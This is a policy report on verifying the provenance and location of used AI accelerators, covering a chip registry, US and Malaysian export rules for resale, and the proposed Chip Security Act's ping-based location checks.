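The following example, with invented numbers, shows what a registry would add. Suppose a registry opened in January 2025. It covers every AI accelerator made since then, and owners of older chips may register them voluntarily. The officer's pallet has eight servers with 64 H100s in total, each on its own board. A dealer in Texas says he owns all of them and is selling them to a company in Malaysia. The officer starts each server, runs attestation with her own verifier and looks up the results in the registry.

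Forty-five boards match, meaning the chips are genuine and the registry lists the dealer as their owner. This supports his story, but it does not make the export lawful or prove that he is honest. In the Gatekeeper case, Lenovo could truthfully have registered its first 60 baseboards to Hao Global, and an officer checking them on the way to the airport would have found a match. The registry would have become useful later, when an inspector asked Hao Global to produce the boards.

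Six boards do not match their entries. The registry still lists three as belonging to a cloud company in Oregon. The dealer has an invoice from October, so the officer calls the company, which confirms the sale and admits it forgot to report it. One chip has the right key but the wrong board serial number, and the dealer produces a repair bill that explains the change.

The registry lists the other two chips as scrapped in 2025. They are intact, so those entries are either false or mistaken. This is the best lead from the pallet, but the dealer may not be at fault. The recycler could have sold working chips it had promised to destroy, and the dealer could have bought them in good faith.

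Nine genuine chips have no entry in the registry. The servers' production dates show that the factory made four of these chips in March 2025, when registration was compulsory. Either the manufacturer made a mistake or the chips left the supply chain before anyone registered them, so the officer holds them and asks Nvidia.

The other five date from 2023 and 2024, before the registry opened. The main weakness of any new registry is the chips that predate it. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his system needs, and that governments might not even be able to find them. Some are in China, and Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024 alone, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025).

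How suspicious the officer should be of the five depends on how many honest owners have joined. Suppose that 5% of older chips on the used market are diverted and that nobody registers a diverted chip. If no honest owner has registered either, a missing entry tells her nothing and the chance of diversion stays at 5%. If half the honest chips are in the registry, it rises to about 10%:

odds = 50/950 × 1/0.5 ≈ 0.105

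If 95% of them are, it rises to about 51%:

odds = 50/950 × 1/0.05 ≈ 1.05

A voluntary registry with few members would therefore cause many honest sellers trouble and catch few smugglers.

Four boards do not respond, even in a server that the officer knows is working. Without power they cannot sign anything, so she has only the engravings on the chips, the dealer's invoices and whatever the workshop or the previous owner can confirm. She should not assume that they came from the same place as the 45 matching boards. Unlike the working boards, they also raise the question of waste.

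Reading all 64 GPUs is worthwhile because a random sample of ten would have had a 34% chance of missing all six mismatches. The officer needs only eight start-ups to do it, since starting a server lets her read all eight of its GPUs.

### The B300s on China Telecom's network

In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, read the identities of suspicious Nvidia chips remotely. It announced on 22 October that it had found 32 B300s through monitoring pages exposed to the internet. The pages came from DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool that data-centre operators use to monitor their GPUs' health. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), anyone could read the exact models and unique device identifiers without a password.

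Location databases place the pages' internet addresses in China. The Information reported that the addresses belonged to the state-owned carrier China Telecom, although Lava's post did not name the carrier. The 32 chips were among 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at addresses in China. Of these, 374 were from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, and about 86% of those were in groups of eight, as they would be in AI servers.

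An internet address shows where traffic appears to enter the network, which may not be where the hardware is. Lava warned that a proxy, a virtual private network or a tunnel could carry traffic through China from a server in another country. Tom's Hardware reported that Lava could not say exactly where in China Telecom's network the chips were. Lava said that its finding did not establish an export-control violation. Even if the chips are in China, the monitoring pages do not show who sent them there or whether the sender had a licence.

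The model names and identifiers were also unsigned. Lava read them from the monitoring software's display and did not challenge the chips to prove their identity. There is no particular reason to think the operator faked them, since it apparently exposed the pages by accident, but an attested reply from the chips would be stronger evidence.

The device identifiers may be more useful to an investigator than the internet addresses. If Nvidia or a server maker recorded the identifiers at the factory, it could look up the 32 chips and name the companies that first bought them. The investigator could then ask each company, such as a buyer of B300s in Malaysia, to show that it still has the chips or explain who it sold them to.

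## US export rules for reselling a used accelerator

Under US export rules, whether an owner may sell a chip depends on the chip's model, destination and user, and on the date of the sale. Tracing a chip's past owners therefore does not show whether they were allowed to sell it. The rules treat used accelerators the same as new ones, so a chip's age matters only for checking what the seller says about its past.

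### Classifying a used A100

BIS gives each type of controlled product a code. Advanced chips are 3A090, computers built around them are 4A090, and some servers have related codes ending in ".z", such as 5A992.z. A reseller can check whether a code applies by looking up the model's performance. The A100, which came out two years before the controls, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the 4,800 threshold.

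US export rules can apply to a server that has never been in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but the rules cover many foreign-made chips too. A covered chip stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server, according to the National Law Review (2026).

The date of the original export can matter a great deal. A100s shipped to a data centre in Singapore in 2021, for example, could not have broken chip controls that began in October 2022. Some servers store a GPU's production date, which can disprove a claimed 2021 export if the GPU was made later, such as in March 2023. An earlier production date cannot confirm the claim, because a GPU made in February 2021 might have stayed in an American warehouse until 2024.

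### The May 2025 guidance

The guidance on diversion that BIS issued on 13 May 2025 is the closest thing resellers have to a checklist. Some of its eleven warning signs are little use in second-hand sales. For example, one is that the customer received no exports of advanced chips before October 2022, which is true of almost any firm buying its first used A100s. Others would worry any seller, such as delivery to a law office or a freight company, an address shared with a blacklisted firm, or a customer who won't say where its parent company is based.

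The Bureau of Industry and Security also recommends that sellers check when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether the order fits its business. The customer should sign a certificate naming the end user and the intended use. If the chips are going to a data centre, the seller should get a written statement that the data centre has the power, cooling and space to run them, and preferably visit the site or send an independent auditor. Sellers should take extra care with data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

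The guidance's most relevant advice for dealers is to ask whether the customer will use the chips, keep them in stock or resell them and, if reselling, to whom. The customer should also promise to pass the export requirements on to later buyers. The guidance does not tell sellers to find out where a chip has been, and it does not mention serial numbers.

Two general prohibitions partly fill this gap. Nobody may proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, or "self-blind" to avoid finding out. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability of a violation, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

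Suppose someone offers a dealer 20 H100 servers with no labels and no invoices from before the last owner. Being unable to name the first buyer does not by itself break the rules, but the dealer cannot choose to avoid asking. He should read the identifiers stored in the hardware, request the earlier invoices and ask the server maker whether the identifiers match a sale it knows about. If the answers suggest that the servers were probably diverted, he must stop the deal.

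If nobody answers the dealer's questions, he has to use his judgement. Missing invoices are less worrying from a bankrupt start-up than from a seller who also wants the servers sent to a freight company. The guidance does not specify when a dealer has asked enough, so a cautious one would turn down the second seller.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for exports and reexports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for transfers within these countries. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The requirement took effect on 19 November, but BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

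BIS reviews each application individually. It considers US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work and how far the country cooperates on enforcement. The seller doesn't need a licence under this requirement if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but must report the transaction by the first business day of the following month.

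According to the National Law Review, the report lists the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the classification code, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date. None of these identifies an individual server. BIS could learn that an American-owned company in Singapore had received 40 A100 servers, but an inspector who found 40 such servers there two years later could not tell from the report whether they were the same ones. The report also omits the chips' age and whether they are new or used.

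A separate control applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese for this purpose if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

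For A100s, the threshold works out as

12,000,000 / 4,992 ≈ 2,403.8

so 2,404 of them would exceed it, or 301 eight-GPU servers. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that 758 H100s or 223 B300s would be enough. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't escape the control by spreading its servers across several buildings.

The seller has to obtain information about how the data centre screens its own customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the matter first. This is stricter than anything the 2025 guidance requires regarding a chip's past, because a lack of information alone can block the sale.

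The control continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, it needs a licence even if the servers don't move. This applies to whoever then has the chips, including a second or third owner who took no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already provided large amounts of computing to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. An exception covers systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

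### Past rentals as part of a server's provenance

BIS also used the November rule to reinterpret an older one. Since November 2023, companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this always covered chips for a data centre where such a company had remote use of more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

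This surprised many lawyers because BIS had previously taken a different position on cloud computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's account of the earlier law "contestable".

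Suppose a Malaysian data centre bought H100s in 2024 and rented most of their computing power to a Chinese company. On BIS's disputed reading of the rules, the original export may have been illegal, even though the servers went to the destination listed in the export papers. A buyer in 2027 would need to know who had rented the servers as well as who had owned them. Labels, sales records and attestation reports don't show who rented them, so the buyer would have to ask for the data centre's customer records.

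A data centre that imported its A100s in 2021 does not have this problem with the original export, which predates both the 2022 controls and the 2023 rule. In this respect, an old server with a documented import date is a safer purchase than a recent one.

### One sale in Singapore

Suppose a Singapore data centre imported 40 eight-GPU A100 servers in 2021 and is now selling them to a firm across town. The buyer will use them to run its own AI models. The servers contain 320 GPUs, with a combined TPP of

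320 × 4,992 = 1,597,440

That is about 13% of 12 million, so the buyer could not cross the data-centre threshold with these servers alone, even if it rented all of them to Chinese companies. Whether the seller needs a licence therefore depends on the destination and the buyer's ownership.

| Buyer in Singapore | Sale on 18 November 2026 | Sale on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owned in Singapore | No licence | Licence, which BIS considers case by case |
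| Subsidiary of an American company | No licence | No licence, if the seller files the monthly report |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence | Licence, which BIS would usually refuse unless a special policy for slower chips applies |

The first column of dates is simplified. A worldwide licence requirement from January 2025 was still in the regulations on 18 November, but BIS had announced that it would not enforce that requirement, and the new rule removed it. For most buyers in Singapore, the November requirement was therefore the first that mattered in practice.

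The Chinese-owned buyer needed a licence on both dates. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, after companies questioned whether the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The seller has to identify the buyer's ultimate parent, since a firm incorporated in Singapore can have its ultimate parent in Shenzhen.

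Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect on 19 November may continue under the old rules if they are completed within 30 days, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A contract signed before that date would probably not be enough if the servers were still in their racks on the 19th. A dated collection record would help the seller show when the shipment left.

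Customs officers would not normally see this sale, because the servers never cross a border. Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that "We do not enforce America's export controls", but added that companies should not use Singapore to get around them, according to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*. So the buyer and seller have to do most of the checking themselves.

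### The evidence each side needs

The seller needs to know what the chips are and who is really buying them, while the buyer needs to know that nobody diverted the chips earlier. The table lists the main evidence for the Singapore sale and what happens if the servers have lost their identifying marks.

| Evidence | Who needs it | If the marks are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model and TPP | Seller, to classify the goods | Little difference if the server starts; a dead board may be hard to identify |
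| Import papers from 2021 and any later invoices | Both, to rule out an earlier violation | Nobody can tie the papers to the machines unless their electronic identities match |
| Buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent | Seller, to see whether a licence is necessary | No difference |
| Intended use and any remote customers | Seller, with records from the buyer | No difference |
| Licence, or monthly report for an American-owned buyer | Seller obtains or files it; buyer should ask for proof | No difference if the model is known |
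| Date of collection and delivery | Both, if the shipment was under way on 19 November | The papers may show that 40 servers moved, but not which 40 |

A missing label is a serious obstacle to the sale if the seller cannot identify the chip model, or if the buyer has other reasons for suspicion and cannot confirm that the machine's history was lawful.

Suppose six of the 40 servers have no labels. Five of them start and report board serial numbers that match the 2021 invoice, so their sale can go ahead once the seller has a licence. The sixth will not start and has no readable numbers inside. The simplest course is to leave it out and sell the other 39.

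The buyer should save the electronic identities of those 39 servers with the invoice and licence. BIS does not ask for these identities in the monthly report, but the buyer will need them when it resells the servers.

### Used chips for China

In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications to export chips in the H200's class to China case by case. It had generally refused them before. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making more for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. The recipient must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must verify the chip's performance (Federal Register, 2026). The rule also limits the volume that can go to China.

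These conditions are for manufacturers selling new chips. A dealer with used A100s could easily certify that selling them would not take up factory capacity, since Nvidia stopped making that model in 2024. The test is harder to arrange, because to sell its servers to Shenzhen under this policy, the Singapore data centre would apparently have to send the chips to an American laboratory first. The test is the only physical examination of a chip in the export rules discussed here, and it covers performance, not wear or previous ownership.

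The November rule kept this policy. A&O Shearman lists "certain lower-performance items" for China as still eligible for case-by-case review, while BIS presumes it will refuse licences for other advanced chips. Every H200 shipment still needs a licence, and Chinese customs was blocking H200s in mid-2026. A trader who offers used H200s in Shenzhen and cites the January policy should be able to produce the licence and the laboratory's report.

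### Malaysia's own permits

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required its own trade permit for anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin or moving them through Malaysia to another country. Anyone doing either must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice, according to Profit's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). The reports mention no exemption for used chips.

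It is less clear whether importers need a permit too. Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, writes that the rule covers chips "entering or leaving" the country, whereas Profit mentions only exports and goods passing through. If the Singapore data centre sold its 40 servers to a firm in Johor, just across the border, it would need a BIS licence and should ask the Malaysian trade ministry about a permit. Even then, it might not be able to deliver them, because servers from 2021 may exceed Malaysia's age limit.

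The permit rule lets an officer stop a pallet of H100s passing through Kuala Lumpur without a permit, even if she cannot prove that the final buyer is in China. She still has to establish that the goods are H100s, which is harder when labels are missing. Malaysian authorities made seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June and October 2026, so some of this enforcement is happening at the border.

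Malaysia's position on the US rules also differs from Singapore's. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported the government's position the day before the November rule took effect. A Malaysian reseller therefore has less reason to hope that its government will overlook a missing BIS licence.

### What the rules cost

Companies in the region complain mainly of delay and uncertainty. The Business Times' article, by the head of PwC Singapore's customs practice, says shipments to Singapore were stalling in November while suppliers worked out what the rule required. Suppliers including Nvidia had reportedly paused or reduced deliveries, though Singapore's government said the reports were unconfirmed. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies, expects "delays of months" for new projects by companies with Chinese links. CNA's *US chip export curbs test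 Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports that he considers traders who buy servers in Singapore and ship them on to be among the most affected.

Delay can be expensive for a buyer of used servers. On Zeoli's estimates, an A100 earns its owner a surplus of about $3,800 to $7,200 a year. If the 320 GPUs in the Singapore sale sat idle for three months while BIS considered the application, the loss would be

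320 × $3,800 × 3/12 ≈ $304,000

at the low estimate and about $576,000 at the high one. The seller could avoid much of this by running the servers until the licence arrived, if it still had room for them.

Licensing costs take up a larger share of the price in small sales. If a licence application cost a hypothetical $20,000 in legal fees and staff time, that would be about a third of the price of one server's eight refurbished A100s at $7,800 each, but less than 1% of the price for 40 such servers. Small dealers may respond by selling only to American-owned companies, which would leave local firms with fewer used chips to choose from.

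Local companies also object to the exception for American ones. The economist Ramkishen Rajan told The Business Times that two companies in the same Singapore building could face different rules because of where their headquarters are (*US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*). Digital Realty, an American data-centre company, said it might have a "better operating advantage". But Singtel, the Singapore telecoms company, expected little impact on its own business, partly because it had already installed two-thirds of its AI service's planned capacity. The rule was only about two weeks old in early December, and nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of lost sales.

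### Whether licences would catch smugglers

The best argument for the five-country requirement is that smugglers have used these countries. Hendrichs told CNA that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the previous two years went through Southeast Asia. Greg Lui allegedly named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no licence at the time. Under the November rule, the seller would have to apply to BIS before shipping, so officials would see the supposed customer's name while the servers were still in California.

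They would then have to notice that something was wrong. Alan Hao Hsu lied to Lenovo about his customers, and a smuggler can lie on a licence application too. Hsu's company was in Texas, so a similar shell company might also use the American exception for a delivery to Malaysia. BIS would receive a monthly report, but only after the servers had shipped.

Enforcement therefore depends on having enough staff to question applications, compare reports and visit buyers. The November rule gives BIS more of all this work, but it can't fund more officers because Congress sets the agency's budget. If staffing doesn't keep up, honest companies may wait longer for licences and false applications may get less attention.

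Information from insiders could make up for some of this. The Senate passed a bill in May 2026 to encourage whistleblowers to report violations of the chip controls. A tip led agents to the relabelled chips in the Gatekeeper case. A worker who has packed the servers or peeled off the labels can give investigators details that licence forms don't cover. Such information matters most for used chips, because the manufacturer's records may end several owners before the illegal sale.

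## The Chip Security Act and location checks

Neither a licence nor a monthly report to BIS shows whether the buyer still has a server a year later. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may pass in December 2026, would require a way to check that nobody has diverted advanced AI chips sent abroad to China. Software that locates the chip could meet this requirement, but inspections or written assurances could also be enough.

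Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members introduced their version the same month (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised text in March 2026. On 28 June, the bill's House sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a further revised version to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Congressional leaders had not released the final wording by 5 December, so the June terms could still change.

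### What the June text requires

The June text covers chips and computers in the classes that BIS already controls, including 3A090 and 4A090, if companies design or market them for data centres. These include the A100, H100, H200 and B300, and the servers built around them. Central processors and network switch chips are exempt. The text applies to covered chips regardless of their age or condition.

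The Commerce Department would choose among four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips;
- periodic certifications that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation the department considers reliable;
- ping-based location checks, in which the chip answers a message from a trusted server;
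- any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

A company that certifies its chips must keep continuous, secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company could do this for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a dealer who gives up control of a server when selling it could not.

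Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others the department adds. The mechanisms therefore check only for diversion to these countries. If a Chinese-owned company illegally bought servers in Malaysia and ran them there, the servers could pass every location check.

The department could vary the requirements by region and company. The table shows what the deadlines would be if the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026.

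| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the best mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and first mechanisms | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms from that review, if the department wants them | Two more years | 31 December 2030 |

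The final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. Companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The reports could also cover tampering, including failed attempts. But since the rule could omit this reporting requirement, a chip could stop responding without anyone having to tell BIS.

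The department could also keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user, and could demand the information for it from anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or exports the chips. The record would be close to a chip registry, although the text does not mention production dates or past owners. An officer with access could look up who should have a server now, but could trace its earlier owners only if BIS kept the old entries.

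### How the bill has changed since May 2025

The original bill required every covered chip to have a mechanism that could verify its location. The later versions give the department more choice and more time.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Location verification | Audits, certifications, pings or other methods |
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year |
| Evidence of diversion or tampering | Exporters must report it | The department may require reports |
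| Stronger mechanisms later | Yes, after a further study | Yes, after a further study |

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the 2025 requirements. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, dated 15 July 2025, already listed audits and certifications as alternatives to location pings. By August, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* had extended the deadline to a year.

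The strength of the main requirement has changed too. The committee's March 2026 text called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June text replaces this phrase with "to the extent consistent with" the department's recommendations to Congress. If the department recommended only weak checks, it apparently would not have to require stronger ones.

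Rehman, who says she has no legal background, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of random or short-notice ones. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare. The Supermicro-related case supports her objection, since the defendants allegedly had time to put stickers on dummy servers before the planned visit.

### Chips already abroad, and chips that change hands

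The requirement applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a covered chip. The June text does not exempt chips that left the United States earlier, but it also does not require their owners to add a mechanism while they keep them. The requirement therefore seems to apply to these chips the next time they change hands or cross a border.

Suppose a data centre in Singapore has had an A100 server since 2021, and the final rule takes effect at the end of 2027. The table gives the most natural reading of the text, which the department could clarify in its regulations.

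| What the owner does in 2028 | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Keeps the server where it is | No new mechanism, though the department may ask about it for its record |
| Moves it to another of its sites in Singapore | No new mechanism if the user and use stay the same |
| Sells it to another user in Singapore | In-country transfer, so the server needs a mechanism |
| Sends it to Malaysia | Reexport, so the server needs a mechanism |
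| Puts it in storage | No separate rule |
| Scraps it in Singapore | No separate rule, though selling it to a recycler may count as a transfer |

The text mentions disposal only in the conditions for certification. It does not explain how to close a scrapped chip's record or who should confirm that the chip no longer exists, and it has no exemption for broken chips. A dead A100 board sent to a workshop in Malaysia would apparently still need a mechanism, which could only be an audit, a certification or some other physical check.

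A firmware update might add location checks to old chips that still work. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says this could work for chips that have already left the country. But someone would have to install the update, and a smuggler has no reason to.

The bill exempts chips inside the United States, so Lenovo's sale to Hao Global in Texas would not have required a location-check mechanism. Alan Hao Hsu would have had to add one before exporting the boards, and he probably would not have done so. The bill would work better against domestic buyers like him if Nvidia put the software in every chip at the factory, but the June text does not require this.

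### How a timed reply limits distance

A ping-based check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply.

Signals in ordinary glass fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds,

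distance ≤ 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. Signing also takes time. If the chip needs at least 4 milliseconds to sign, the signal was travelling for no more than 6 milliseconds, and the limit falls to 600 km.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip through ordinary fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, but even at that speed the chip could be no more than 1,500 km from Singapore.

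A slow reply is much harder to interpret. After an 80-millisecond reply, the chip could be up to 8,000 km away, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. It may be in China, or in the right data centre with a poor connection. The check can confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply cannot show that it is somewhere else.

Each reply places the chip within a circle around one landmark, so using several landmarks narrows its location to the area where all the circles overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

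Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is about the price of 23 B300 servers in the United States. Their estimate draws on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal in which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared several methods and judged timing the most promising.

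Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could manipulate the network's timing or take control of a landmark. They recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a particular site. Without registration, a reply from Kuala Lumpur would not show whether the chip is supposed to be there.

### What tests have measured

Supporters of the bill often cite a working prototype built for the H100, but Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary" and report no accuracy figure for it. For the method in general, the Foundation for American Innovation gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

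Either would usually be good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell Singapore from Johor, just across the strait. A seller who needed a BIS licence to move servers between Singapore and Johor could therefore move them without one, undetected.

A more detailed test used a newer Nvidia chip, the B200. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes how 169 computers around the world timed replies from a rented server, and the results placed it within 44 km of its claimed site. The timings also ruled out nine of 11 false locations according to the paper's detailed results, but all 11 according to its abstract.

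One of the 169 computers reported a reply faster than was physically possible from that computer's registered location. The location was evidently wrong, and the researchers' method discarded the result. A checker with only three or four landmarks would have more trouble spotting such an error.

This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one server whose operator was not trying to hide its location. The timings also measured the server's network connection, which is easier to test than a signed reply from each chip. No one has yet published a trial on a large number of H100s, or one in which a separate team tried to fool the check.

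### Servers that are switched off

A chip without power or a network connection cannot answer a ping. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method therefore reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored, which is when many diversions happen.

The history of earlier location checks would be more useful to the officer with the unlabelled pallet than a new ping, which would only confirm that the pallet is in her port. If BIS's record showed that the servers were in a Johor data centre when they last answered a ping, in October, she could ask the operator whether it had sold them. To look up that record, she would first have to start the servers and read their identities.

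A dishonest company whose chips don't respond to location checks can also claim that they are in storage because its data centre isn't ready, which was close to the cover story in the Supermicro-related case. Someone has to visit the warehouse to test that claim, so location checks and audits are more useful together than either is alone.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest another check, which would suit stored chips because the chip doesn't need to be running. BIS would pick a chip at random and tell its owner to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a serial number moved from another chip. The June text does not list these requests, but the department could probably allow them as another method.

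Harmless failures could also overwhelm BIS. Suppose that a million exported GPUs were subject to location checks, and that 1% failed each month because they were in storage or under repair. These invented numbers would give BIS 10,000 harmless failures a month to separate from real diversions. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would add enough work for ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Each employee would have 1,000 failures a month to review, as well as regulations to write and licences to process. Grouping the failures by data centre would help, since one broken connection can cause thousands of chips to fail their checks.

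### The dispute over feasibility

Supporters of the bill include conservative groups and AI safety groups. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) calls the bill a practical way to find out where the chips go. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that adding location would require little technical change because chips already send their owners data about temperature and power use. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology have also backed the bill, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. These companies know the problem well, but they might also gain customers from the bill.

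The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has been the main opponent. In July 2025 it and other trade groups asked for a full technical review before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026 the association called the requirements new, untested and "potentially infeasible".

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that this objection is somewhat circular. The trade groups want the technology tested worldwide before Congress requires it, but companies have little reason to run such a test unless Congress requires the technology. Still, large trials are lacking. Some could be run in the year allowed before the final rule, though the June text does not require any.

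Other opponents worry more about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a failed 1990s plan to give the US government a way into encrypted phone calls. The comparison is strained, since a chip can sign a random number without revealing its owner's data. The June text also says it does not direct the department to require kill switches, hardware changes for location checks, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security, though new firmware can still introduce flaws.

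Accounts of Nvidia's position conflict. According to former staffers who spoke to Semafor, the company told congressional staff in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that the checks would be easy to fool. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) repeats their account. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical talks that of course they could locate the chips.

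Foster added that Nvidia had never put this in writing, and the company neither confirmed his account nor replied to requests for comment, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). His account is therefore one person's recollection of a private conversation, but it is plausible because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

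Part of the disagreement is over what the technology has to do. Software can clearly estimate which country a cooperative customer's servers are in, and Nvidia now sells hardware with software that does this. Locating a chip whose owner wants to hide it is much harder, and nobody has shown that it works reliably. The bill needs a capability between these two, because if honest owners' chips regularly respond to location checks, BIS can concentrate on the chips that don't, without knowing where they are.

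### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's software is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that some data-centre operators already use. In December 2025 an Nvidia official said the software could estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. This is essentially the ping-based method, with Nvidia running the landmark servers.

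The service was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. During an audit, these customers will be able to use the software to show BIS where their equipment is. Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

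Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). If Nvidia has 20 million GPUs in approved countries, that would be about 0.5% of them.

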